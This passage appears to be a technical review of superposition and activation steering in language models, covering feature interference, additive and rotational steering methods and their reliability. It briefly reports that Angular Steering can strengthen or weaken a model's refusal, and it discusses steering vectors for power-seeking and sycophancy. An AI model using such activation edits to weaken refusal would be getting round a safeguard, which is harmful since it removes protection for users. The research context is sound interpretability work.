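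But the effect is small. If two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 30 degrees, an exponent of 2.42 means an even mixture breaks it at about 32 degrees.

The contrastive result also held in five other models: Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Changing the model, layers, threshold, source of the texts or measure of the response gave mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

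Imperfect estimates of the feature directions may hide a larger effect. In a toy network that removes noise from its inputs, where the true features are known, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values, because the toy network differs greatly from a language model.

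An exponent above 2 does not show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 also does not show that the model computes in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that an exponent of 2 would rule out privileging more directions than there are dimensions, but the contrastive test used only 33 directions. A model with few, perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each could also have an exponent above 2. They also acknowledge that plateaus may occur because the model tends to return unusual activations to the region where normal ones lie, without correcting individual features.

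The test also adds artificial disturbances instead of tracking the interference that active features cause in ordinary text. A more direct test would compare the errors in feature readouts before and after a layer. This comparison is possible in a toy network but not in a language model, where the correct feature values are unknown.

### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Most evidence that language models store features in superposition is indirect as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly cite the success of SAEs at finding interpretable directions. But according to Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Probes have a similar weakness, because a feature they can read may play no role in the model's computation. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently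 wide MLP with random weights allows accurate linear readouts of every pairwise AND.

The case is stronger for tokens because their directions are known exactly and must overlap when tokens outnumber dimensions, as they do in the one-layer transformer of Turner and colleagues. We cannot infer from this how many abstract features a large model stores, or whether their values can be recovered.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence from neurons that first suggested superposition. The best-known examples came from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. When the architecture is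 improved but the model size and training data stay the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts together, it should have done so in the improved model too. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in language models have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. inneratom-ai also summarises a test from the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues. In the test, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons on each token in the selected parts of a Qwen model raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

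In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still write a single concept. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

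The residual stream can still contain interference. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. A typical deep model has about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if every neuron writes exactly one concept. If a vector means the same thing in most layers, the model also can't avoid interference by giving each layer its own set of meanings. However, the stream could hold few features if many neurons write the same ones.

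The neuron findings bear more directly on computation in superposition. In the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, and in the network trained on fourth powers, each neuron takes part in many unrelated calculations, so neurons with one main function do not fit this pattern. Shone and Dunlap did find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which would also be expected with a shared code. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, whereas a random code would assign neurons without regard to meaning.

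## Steering by adding or rescaling a direction

If a model represents features as directions, adding a feature's direction to the residual stream should make the model behave as though that feature were more active. This sometimes works very well. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. But such edits also change the readouts of other features, and their effects vary across inputs.

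### Four kinds of edit

Steering starts from a unit vector u that represents a property such as positive sentiment. Researchers often calculate it as a difference in means, the average activation on texts with the property minus the average on texts without it. There are four simple ways to change the component of h along u. The table shows what each does to components of 2 and −1, with α, c and λ all equal to 3.

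| Edit | New vector | 2 becomes | −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add α | h + αu | 5 | 2 |
| Set to c | h + (c − u·h)u | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply by λ | h + (λ − 1)(u·h)u | 6 | −3 |
| Remove | h − (u·h)u | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying only strengthens what is already there. It cannot introduce a missing feature, and it pushes a negative component further in the wrong direction.

Clamping an SAE feature is closely related to setting a component. It replaces the feature's weight a_i in the SAE's weighted sum with a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add the SAE's approximation error back afterwards, so the edit simplifies to

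h′ = h + (c − a_i) w_i

If the feature was inactive, this is the same as adding c w_i. Templeton and colleagues also clamped a feature for errors in code. When they set it to three times its highest normal activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times that activation, a value the feature can never reach by itself, the model was given code with a real bug and predicted the output of the corrected code.

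When feature directions overlap, removing the component along one of them does not remove exactly one feature. Suppose two features have values of 2 and 1, and their unit directions w_1 and w_2 have a cosine of 0.3. The component along w_1 is 2.3, including 0.3 of interference from the second feature. Subtracting all of it leaves h = w_2 − 0.3 w_1, so the first feature reads zero, but the second reads 0.91 instead of its true value of 1. Subtracting only the first feature's true value of 2 leaves h = w_2, and the first feature still reads 0.3 even though it has been removed.

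Setting a component moves every activation to the same point along u, however far it has to move. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, choose that point on a scale from the average of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones. In their tests, this steered about as well as adding a fixed amount, so its main advantage is that the strength is easier to interpret.

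### Leakage into other readouts

All four edits add some multiple α of one direction w_i, so they change the readout of every other feature j by α(w_i·w_j). This leakage is proportional to α and, when α is positive, has the same sign as the overlap. With α = 10, the readout rises by 3 for a feature whose cosine with w_i is 0.3 and falls by 3 for one whose cosine is −0.3.

Steering can also affect unrelated features because there are so many of them. Suppose a stream of 4,096 dimensions holds 65,536 features with random directions, whose overlaps are typically 1/64, and a feature looks active once its readout exceeds 0.5. Ignoring all other interference, steering at strength 5 makes no inactive feature look active, while strength 10 makes about 45 look active and strength 20 about 3,600. Leakage into each readout grows linearly with steering strength, but doubling the strength can turn a negligible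 effect after the threshold into a severe one.

These figures hold if later layers read each feature along its own direction. But a layer could read feature j along a direction v_j that is perpendicular to w_i, and then adding w_i would not affect that readout. The effect depends on the virtual weight v_j·w_i, so the cosine between two feature directions only suggests where leakage will occur.

A badly estimated direction also has off-target effects, and these have a different remedy. Suppose the vector that someone adds is u = 0.8 w_i + 0.6 n, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to w_i. The change in the readout of feature j is then

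0.8α(w_i·w_j) + 0.6α(n·w_j)

With α = 10 and a cosine of 0.3, the first term is 2.4. This term is interference, and it would grow to 3 if the estimate were perfect. The second term is estimation error, which better examples would remove. It could be as large as 5.7 if n were as closely aligned with w_j as a direction perpendicular to w_i can be. This could happen, for instance, if the positive examples were also more formal than the negative ones.

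Steering can do damage even along a perfectly estimated direction that overlaps with nothing else, because adding αu can lengthen h, and normalisation then shrinks every other component. If u is perpendicular to h and α equals the length of h, the other components of the normalised copy shrink by 29 percent. At three times that length, they shrink by 68 percent, and the next layer receives mostly the steering vector and little information about the text. Edits that preserve the length of h avoid this growth.

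### How far to push

No single value of α suits every layer, direction or prompt. Residual stream vectors tend to grow with depth, so adding the same steering vector has a smaller relative effect in later layers. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a vector of length 50 by 11 degrees, but a vector of length 200 by only 3. Steering vectors also differ in length. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the lengths of trait vectors vary substantially across layers, and that the trait with the longest vector changes with depth.

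Models may also hardly respond until a push is large enough. If an activation plateau ends at 30 degrees, a perpendicular push has to reach 58 percent of the length of h before the model responds much. However, in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two reasoning benchmarks changed smoothly with α, rising at first and beginning to decline at the highest strength tested. Averaging over many questions could hide abrupt changes on individual ones.

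Ogasawara and colleagues deal with these differences by measuring each vector's useful range and rescaling it to run from −1 to 1. For a vector related to power-seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat, the response flattened out below a multiplier of about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5. An earlier method gives all the vectors in a set a common length, so adding a vector for another trait changes how strongly the others steer.

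Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why more is not always better. They study a simplified model in which the logits are a linear function of the steered vector and training has reproduced the data's probabilities exactly. Let M(y) be the average log-probability of token y in contexts with the target concept, minus its average in contexts without it. Steering along the difference in means then gives each token a probability

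p_α(y) ∝ p_0(y) e^{αM(y)}

where p_0 is its probability without steering. A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the current average, weighted by the steered probabilities. But steering raises that average, so most tokens peak and then decline. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising.

As an example, suppose someone steers towards the sea, and the only possible next words are "sail" with M = 2, "water" with M = 1 and "table" with M = 0:

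| α | "sail" | "water" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Moderate steering makes both nautical words likely, but strong steering leaves almost nothing except "sail". A model steered this strongly would repeat itself even without interference from unrelated features. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept reach their peak probability at lower strengths than words within it, and that the concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. The peaks also depend on the context, so the best strength differs between prompts. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. However, the theory treats a concept as a fixed set of words, which suits a topic better than a trait such as honesty.

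The loss of quality makes it hard to compare steering methods fairly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adding a vector uniformly to Qwen3.6-27B changed its activations more as the strength rose, and the text became less coherent. With two alternative methods, the change in activations grew much less with strength. A method can therefore look stronger only because it degrades the text more. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) avoids this by finding the strength at which each method reaches a chosen level of coherence, then comparing how well the text expresses the trait at that level.

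### AxBench and the choice of feature

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a large benchmark for steering by concept. They took lists of 500 concepts from published labels of SAE features and steered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B while the models followed ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

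The benchmark measures detection separately, as the chance that a method scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Rank-one finetuning (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
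| SAE feature, published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best by a wide margin. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues class as steering rather than finetuning or prompting, ReFT-r1 worked best. It trains one direction jointly for detection and steering. With all the steering methods, increasing the strength made the model follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, it also eventually made the output express the concept less well.

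How well a direction detected a concept had little to do with how well it steered the model. A linear probe recognises a concept almost as well as a difference in means, but steers less than half as well. The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model writes it, because a readout may be tilted to avoid interference from other features. A probe can also rely on properties that merely occur alongside the concept in its training data.

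Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly caused the low SAE scores. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this on Gemma-2-9B by labelling features with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to the features whose activity best predicted it, dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They then tuned the clamped value for each feature, using 20 instructions per candidate value.

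On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method that scores about 0.6 on this model in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen's results are not directly comparable with AxBench's, because they used different and generally more popular concepts, on which prompting also did better. But their controls help separate the causes of the higher scores. Randomly chosen features with their published labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench, and the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their published labels.

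Both sets of results came from the same model, with the same overlaps between its features, so general crowding in the residual stream cannot explain the whole gap between them. Much of the SAEs' poor performance came from choosing and labelling features badly. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for testing what a feature does than for running a product.

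### When steering has the opposite effect

Steering can backfire on some inputs even when the average score is good. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varies widely between behaviours and between individual inputs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that spurious biases contribute to these effects, and that steering some concepts has the opposite of the intended effect.

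In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun et al. (2025) tested how reliably steering vectors work in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about the model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, they calculated a difference-in-means vector from 250 examples and added it at layer 13. They then used 500 other examples to measure how much the vector changed the logit gap between the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that does not. The average change was in the intended direction, but the gap moved the wrong way for about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3 percent in the most reliable dataset to 50 percent in the least.

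Interference could contribute to such reversals, but only in combination with later nonlinear processing. Adding the same vector to every input changes each linear readout by the same amount, so linear leakage alone should affect a given readout with the same sign every time. The differences must come from later layers, whose response depends on the rest of the text. For example, leakage might push a competing feature over a threshold on inputs where the feature was already close to it.

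Braun and colleagues found two geometric measures that predict which datasets give unreliable steering. The first is directional agreement, which is the cosine similarity between each positive-negative pair's activation difference and the average difference. Steering worked better when this similarity was high. The second is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. The examples formed two tight clusters in datasets that were easy to steer and overlapped in the others.

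Low agreement also makes the steering vector short. If all the individual differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector equals the vector's length divided by that common length. With an average cosine of 0.3, the vector is 30 percent as long as each difference. A larger α can make up for the short length, but the direction still won't suit inputs whose own differences point elsewhere.

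More examples would not help much either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that, for most datasets, vectors computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those computed from 500. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs. Still, sampling noise is not the main problem. The average is stable, but for some behaviours it describes the individual cases poorly. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent these behaviours.

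*Curveball Steering* (2026) provides more direct evidence for this. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the local steering direction for a concept differed between regions of activation space. The directions tended to form clearer clusters for behaviours such as power-seeking than for stylistic traits such as humour.

The format of the training examples also changes the vector substantially. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, such as adding instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines as low as 0.07, yet all seven formats steered about equally well on average. This may be because the vectors share a small useful component and otherwise differ. If two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.07 have equal components along one useful direction and are otherwise orthogonal, each of those components is about 0.26. The rest of each vector would not contribute to the intended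 behaviour but could still affect others.

These results come from one older model and from multiple-choice questions, but *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found something similar. About a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. Multiplying the vectors by 8 almost always moved the logits, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. In six of the seven datasets listed, the vector that most often shifted answers as intended came from a different dataset. On one set of questions about self-awareness, the best vector came from questions about accepting correction, although its cosine similarity with the self-awareness set's own vector was −0.42. Picking the best of many vectors favours those that did well by chance, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that each vector simply adds the feature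 it is named after.

Steering along a direction can also fail because the layers after the edit do not turn it into the desired output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this on concepts with one-word answers. At each layer, Billa applied the model's final readout directly to the residual stream and measured how often the correct word ranked first. Across 24 concepts, a concept's highest accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For continents, accuracy peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, accuracy stayed below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

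A small nonlinear network could extract the answers to five tested kinds of facts from Gemma-2-2B's middle layers, so the information was present there. But the final readout got none of them right when applied at that depth, and difference-in-means steering had little or no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, where it also disturbed unrelated prompts less relative to the intended change. This link between the final readout and steering depends on the concepts being comparable. Across the five original kinds of fact, which differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18. The link also concerns effects on the next token, whereas clamping features in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet changed whole responses. A direction therefore need not match the final readout if later layers can process it.

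### Steering several traits at once

Adding two steering vectors combines their leakage. If two unit vectors have cosine ρ and someone adds both with strength 1, each readout rises by 1 + ρ. If the aim is to raise one trait and lower the other, each moves the right way by only 1 − ρ. ORBIT reports cosines for tones of writing that show both problems:

| Pair of tones | Cosine | Change when raising both | Change when raising one and lowering the other |
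|---|---|---|---|
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Any perpendicular pair | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding two steering vectors can overshoot when they reinforce each other, or leave half the intended effect when they partly cancel. If the cosine between them is known, one can choose strengths that compensate. To raise the casual readout by 1 and leave the empathetic one unchanged, one would add 1.27 of the casual vector and subtract 0.58 of the empathetic one. This edit is 13 percent longer than the casual vector alone. The required length rises steeply for similar traits. Ogasawara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between their vectors for power-seeking and for coordination with other AIs. If that is their cosine, an edit that moves one readout without the other has to be twice as long as the single vector, which increases leakage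 into everything else.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested combined steering on warmth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An AI system that acts as a therapist should be warm but not sycophantic, and the two vectors point in similar directions. The table gives scores in percent:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Lower sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
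| Raise warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised and set to a target | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Lowering sycophancy alone reduced warmth by 35 points, and raising warmth alone increased it by only 4.5. Adding those changes to the starting score predicts a warmth of 31.0 for both edits together, and applying both by plain addition gave 30.0. The effects of the two edits seem to have added up, with the off-target effect of the sycophancy vector far outweighing the intended effect of the warmth vector.

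The orthogonalised versions recovered 12 or 13 points without changing the sycophancy score. They calculate how much of each steering vector an activation contains, using coordinates that separate the two vectors, then change those amounts and convert the result back. Mathematically, the final edit is still a sum of multiples of the original vectors. Those vectors still overlap in the residual stream, so later layers receive the same kind of leakage as before. The improvement presumably comes from using different amounts of each vector.

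Even the best combination left the model less warm than it was without steering. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that the two traits are partly linked, but the scores fit several explanations. The model's own directions for the two traits may overlap, which would be interference. The sycophantic examples may have been warmer, which would put some warmth into the sycophancy vector. Or later layers may adjust the warmth of the output based on signs of agreement. Recalculating the sycophancy vector from examples matched for warmth would test the second explanation. If the loss of warmth then disappeared, the original vector was badly estimated.

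Other methods build the separation into training. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) penalises overlap between the vectors it learns, so that they do not cancel, and uses gates to apply each vector only to the tokens that need it. The penalty allows some overlap because this can improve results when traits are related. A few steering vectors can easily be perpendicular to each other in 4,096 dimensions, but they cannot all be perpendicular to every other feature the model stores there. The method therefore removes interference among the steering vectors but can still have side effects on other features.

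Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, reports that combining useful sets of SAE features can reverse their benefit. The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. One set contained features that were especially active on pattern-completion tasks. Another contained features that distinguished reasoning from plain captioning. Zhou multiplied the features' contributions at the image tokens by a scale λ:

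h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1) a_j w_j

Doubling the pattern features (λ = 2) raised accuracy on new synthetic questions by 0.37 percentage points and changed 11 percent of the answers. Editing the union of the two sets lowered accuracy by 1.71 points and changed 15 percent. On NLVR2, a benchmark of natural images, doubling the pattern features raised accuracy by 2.54 points, while editing the union lowered it by 6.29. The average contributions of the two sets had a cosine of −0.33, and Zhou attributes the union's drop in accuracy to destructive interference between them.

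The experiment does not isolate that cause. To match the size of the two edits, Zhou used λ = 0.5 for the union, which halves the features. The experiment therefore compares amplifying one set with weakening both. Weakening features that the model needs would likely hurt performance whether or not their directions overlap. Setting the pattern features to zero changed 57 percent of the answers, and setting both sets to zero changed 77 percent.

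The cosine is also too weak to explain the collapse that Zhou describes. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.33 add up to a vector 1.16 times as long as either one, so most of the signal remains. In a control with shuffled feature sets, the edit with λ = 0.5 changed 14.7 percent of the answers, the same share as the real union on the same data. Accuracy fell by 0.67 points in the control, compared with 1.67 for the real union, so the choice of features may matter for accuracy, but the drift in the answers is not specific to this combination. Doubling each set alone and then both together, with random sets of the same size and edit length as controls, would test whether the combination itself causes the harm.

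## Steering by rotating activations

A transformer layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so adding a steering vector affects the next layer only by rotating the activation. Several methods let the user set the angle of rotation directly instead of choosing how much of the vector to add.

### The angle that addition produces

If h is at an angle θ to the unit vector u, adding αu changes the angle to θ′, where

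tan θ′ = |h| sin θ / (|h| cos θ + α)

When the steering direction u is at right angles to the activation, adding a vector of length 10 along u turns an activation of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 400 by only 1.4 degrees. The angle grows more slowly than the length of the added vector. For an activation of length 100, adding a vector of length 100 turns it by 45 degrees, 200 by 63 degrees and 1,000 by 84 degrees, and no finite length makes it point exactly along u.

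In some models, activation lengths also differ widely between texts at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured them three quarters of the way through seven models. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation was 6 to 9 percent of the average length in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53 percent in Gemma-2-9B. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) treats the activations in a layer as points on a sphere, on the grounds that their lengths vary little. This seems a fair approximation for Llama and Qwen but not for Gemma.

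Aparin and Gaintseva also found that an activation's direction carries most of the information about a concept. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. On one sentiment dataset, a probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 92.5 percent of the time when given the original activations, 92.4 percent when all activations were rescaled to the same length, and 53.4 percent when given only their lengths. Results were similar for the other models and datasets.

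### How Angular Steering works

An early method that preserves length used reflections. Reflecting h across the hyperplane perpendicular to a unit vector n gives h − 2(n·h)n, which reverses the component along n without changing h's length. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects activations associated with unwanted behaviour and then adjusts them to a desired angle. This approximates a rotation without having to store a full matrix in memory for every activation.

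In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate activations within one fixed plane. They run contrasting sets of texts through the model and record the normalised activations that enter each attention and MLP layer. At each of these points, they calculate the difference in means between the sets, which gives a direction. The plane's first axis, u, is the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. For the second axis, b, they take the first principal component of all these directions, remove the part along u and rescale the rest to length one.

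Let p and q be the components of h along u and b. Rotation by an offset φ replaces them with

p′ = p cos φ − q sin φ, q′ = p sin φ + q cos φ

and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Rotation to a target angle θ, measured from u, instead gives

p′ = r cos θ, q′ = r sin θ, where r = √(p² + q²)

Vu and Nguyen's adaptive variant applies the second formula only when p is positive, so it doesn't change activations that point away from u. The table shows how each edit changes two activations with the same in-plane length r.

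| Edit | (2, 1) becomes | (−1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| Rotate to 90° | (0, 2.24) | (0, 2.24) |
| Rotate to 90°, adaptive | (0, 2.24) | (−1, 2) |

An offset keeps the two activations distinct, and rotating back by the same angle recovers the originals. But it may not push every text towards the same behaviour. For example, an offset of 180 degrees reverses both components, which weakens a property where it was present and strengthens it where it was absent.

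Rotating to a target angle sends every activation to the same side but erases its original angle. In the second row, both activations end up at (0, 2.24), so they can no longer be told apart within the plane. The rotation preserves only r, so no later operation on these two components can undo it. The activations may still differ in other directions. Vu and Nguyen also edit the normalised copies, not the stream itself, so the original angle remains in the stream and reaches the final readout.

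*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes a weak result to this loss. Target angles from −90 to 150 degrees at a single layer improved sycophancy scores by only 2.2 points on average, and the paper argues that one fixed angle suits all-or-nothing behaviours better than graded ones. That may be right, but Ogasawara and colleagues found that setting a component to a fixed value, which also erases differences between activations, steered about as well as addition. The edit may instead have been too small. If an activation's projection onto the plane has 20 percent of its length, no rotation within the plane can raise the activation's cosine with u above 0.2.

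### When addition and removal are rotations

Vu and Nguyen show that addition and removal are special cases of rotation in the plane that contains h and u. Adding a positive multiple of u turns h towards u, subtracting one turns it away, and removing the component along u leaves h at 90 degrees to u. Rescaling the result to h's original length gives the same vector as rotating h.

This equivalence holds only in the plane of h and u, which is different for every activation, as is the angle that corresponds to a given α. It fails in Vu and Nguyen's fixed plane. Removing the component along u takes (2, 1) to (0, 1), whereas rotating to 90 degrees takes it to (0, 2.24), which more than doubles the component along b.

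If the activation's length is not restored after an addition, the next layer still receives the same normalised copy as it would after a rotation to the same direction. Later layers may receive different inputs, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the same output turns a long vector less than a short one.

### Interference from features in the plane

Vu and Nguyen argue that rotation limits interference because it changes only two of the stream's m dimensions. But addition changes only one. When a rotation changes p to p′ and q to q′, the readout of feature j changes by

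(p′ − p)(u·w_j) + (q′ − q)(b·w_j)

The first term is the same kind of leakage that addition causes, but addition does not cause the second. Suppose p is 10, q is 0, and feature j is perpendicular to u but has a cosine of 0.3 with b. Rotating by 90 degrees turns (10, 0) into (0, 10) and raises the readout of feature j by 3. Removing the component along u would also lower the target readout by 10, but would not change the readout of feature j. The rotation moves the activation by 14.1, compared with 10 for removal, so its typical leakage into features with random directions is 41 percent larger.

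Rotation in a fixed plane has one advantage over addition: it preserves the length of h, so normalisation does not shrink the components outside the plane. Rotation towards u in the plane of h and u lacks this advantage, because increasing the component along u while keeping the length fixed shrinks the rest of h. For example, rotating an activation perpendicular to u until its cosine with u is 0.7 shrinks the rest by 29 percent, as much as an addition that reaches the same cosine does after normalisation.

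Vu and Nguyen compared the two planes by measuring the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. For Gemma-2-9B, perplexity was 2.2 without steering, and the highest value at any angle was 2.3 in the fixed plane and 35 in the plane of h and u. They conclude that the fixed plane isolates the target feature better. However, rotating to the same angle changes the activation much more in the plane of h and u, because all of h lies in that plane. Rotating to 0 degrees there replaces the activation with a multiple of u and deletes everything else it encoded about the text. A fair test would compare the planes at settings that change the target behaviour equally.

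Which rotation does least damage depends on how the other features are arranged. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix the activation's length and its final cosine with u, then look for the vector x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ over the directions f of the other features. This is the average squared change in those features' readouts. If the features point evenly in all directions, the best edit is the direct rotation from h towards u. Otherwise, a detour can be better.

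For example, let h and u be perpendicular unit vectors and let the target cosine be 0.5. Suppose that the other features tend to have components of the same sign along u and along a third perpendicular direction v, with a correlation of 0.5. The direct rotation gives 0.5u + 0.87h and causes damage of 0.268. Moving to 0.5u + 0.84h − 0.21v reduces the damage to 0.215, because the −0.21v term interferes destructively with the 0.5u term and partly cancels its effect on features that share both directions.

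Nguyen and colleagues could not list a model's features, so they replaced Σ with the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations. In four models, this changed benchmark accuracy, averaged over steering strengths, by at most about 0.3 percentage points in either direction compared with direct rotation. They also report correlations below −0.9 between their damage measure and accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B. But the data points came from different steering strengths, so any measure that grows with strength would probably correlate with accuracy.

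Aparin and Gaintseva tested detours by keeping the length and the cosine with u fixed while tilting the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees. This raised perplexity by 22 to 23 percent on average. Tilting towards directions in which activations vary a lot did the most harm, which suggests that damage depends on direction, as Nguyen and colleagues assume. A carefully chosen detour might still help, but these results suggest that it is hard to do much better than direct rotation.

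### Results around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, rotating activations to target angles 10 degrees apart. They mainly tested refusal, which they could strengthen or weaken by changing the angle. Carefully tuned vector addition worked about equally well.

They also steered two pairs of emotions (happiness and sadness, anger and calm) while a model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the emotion in each answer. The happiness score was low at 0 degrees, rose gradually until 140 degrees, and fell sharply between 290 and 310. Asked how it was feeling, the model answered "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." at 0 degrees and described itself as full of joy at 230. Anger was high up to 50 degrees, fell gradually between 60 and 120, and eventually returned.

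These results show a graded effect that does not depend only on the component along u. That component is the same at 80 and 280 degrees, which have the same cosine. Yet happiness was still rising at 80 degrees and had apparently not started to fall at 280, so the second axis must matter too. The emotion experiments did not compare rotation with addition or measure how much other abilities suffered.

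To test general ability, Vu and Nguyen used six benchmarks of 100 questions each, with the plane and direction from the refusal experiments. Under the adaptive variant, most models stayed close to their unsteered accuracy at every rotation angle. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy dropped between 160 and 280 degrees. With 100 questions per benchmark, a change of a few points could be chance. The adaptive condition may explain part of the stability, because activations on ordinary questions tend to point away from the refusal direction, and the method doesn't rotate activations that do. It must have rotated some, though, since accuracy fell considerably when Vu and Nguyen used the same condition in the plane of h and u.

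Without the adaptive condition, the 7- to 14-billion-parameter models stayed coherent, but the two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, sometimes in the wrong language. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference, arguing that smaller models have less room to keep features apart, but they did not measure overlaps between features. Smaller models might also be worse at recovering from any edit, or the plane might hold a larger share of their activations, which would make the same angle a bigger edit. One could separate these explanations by measuring how strongly known features overlap with the plane, and by comparing models at edits that move activations by the same fraction of their length.

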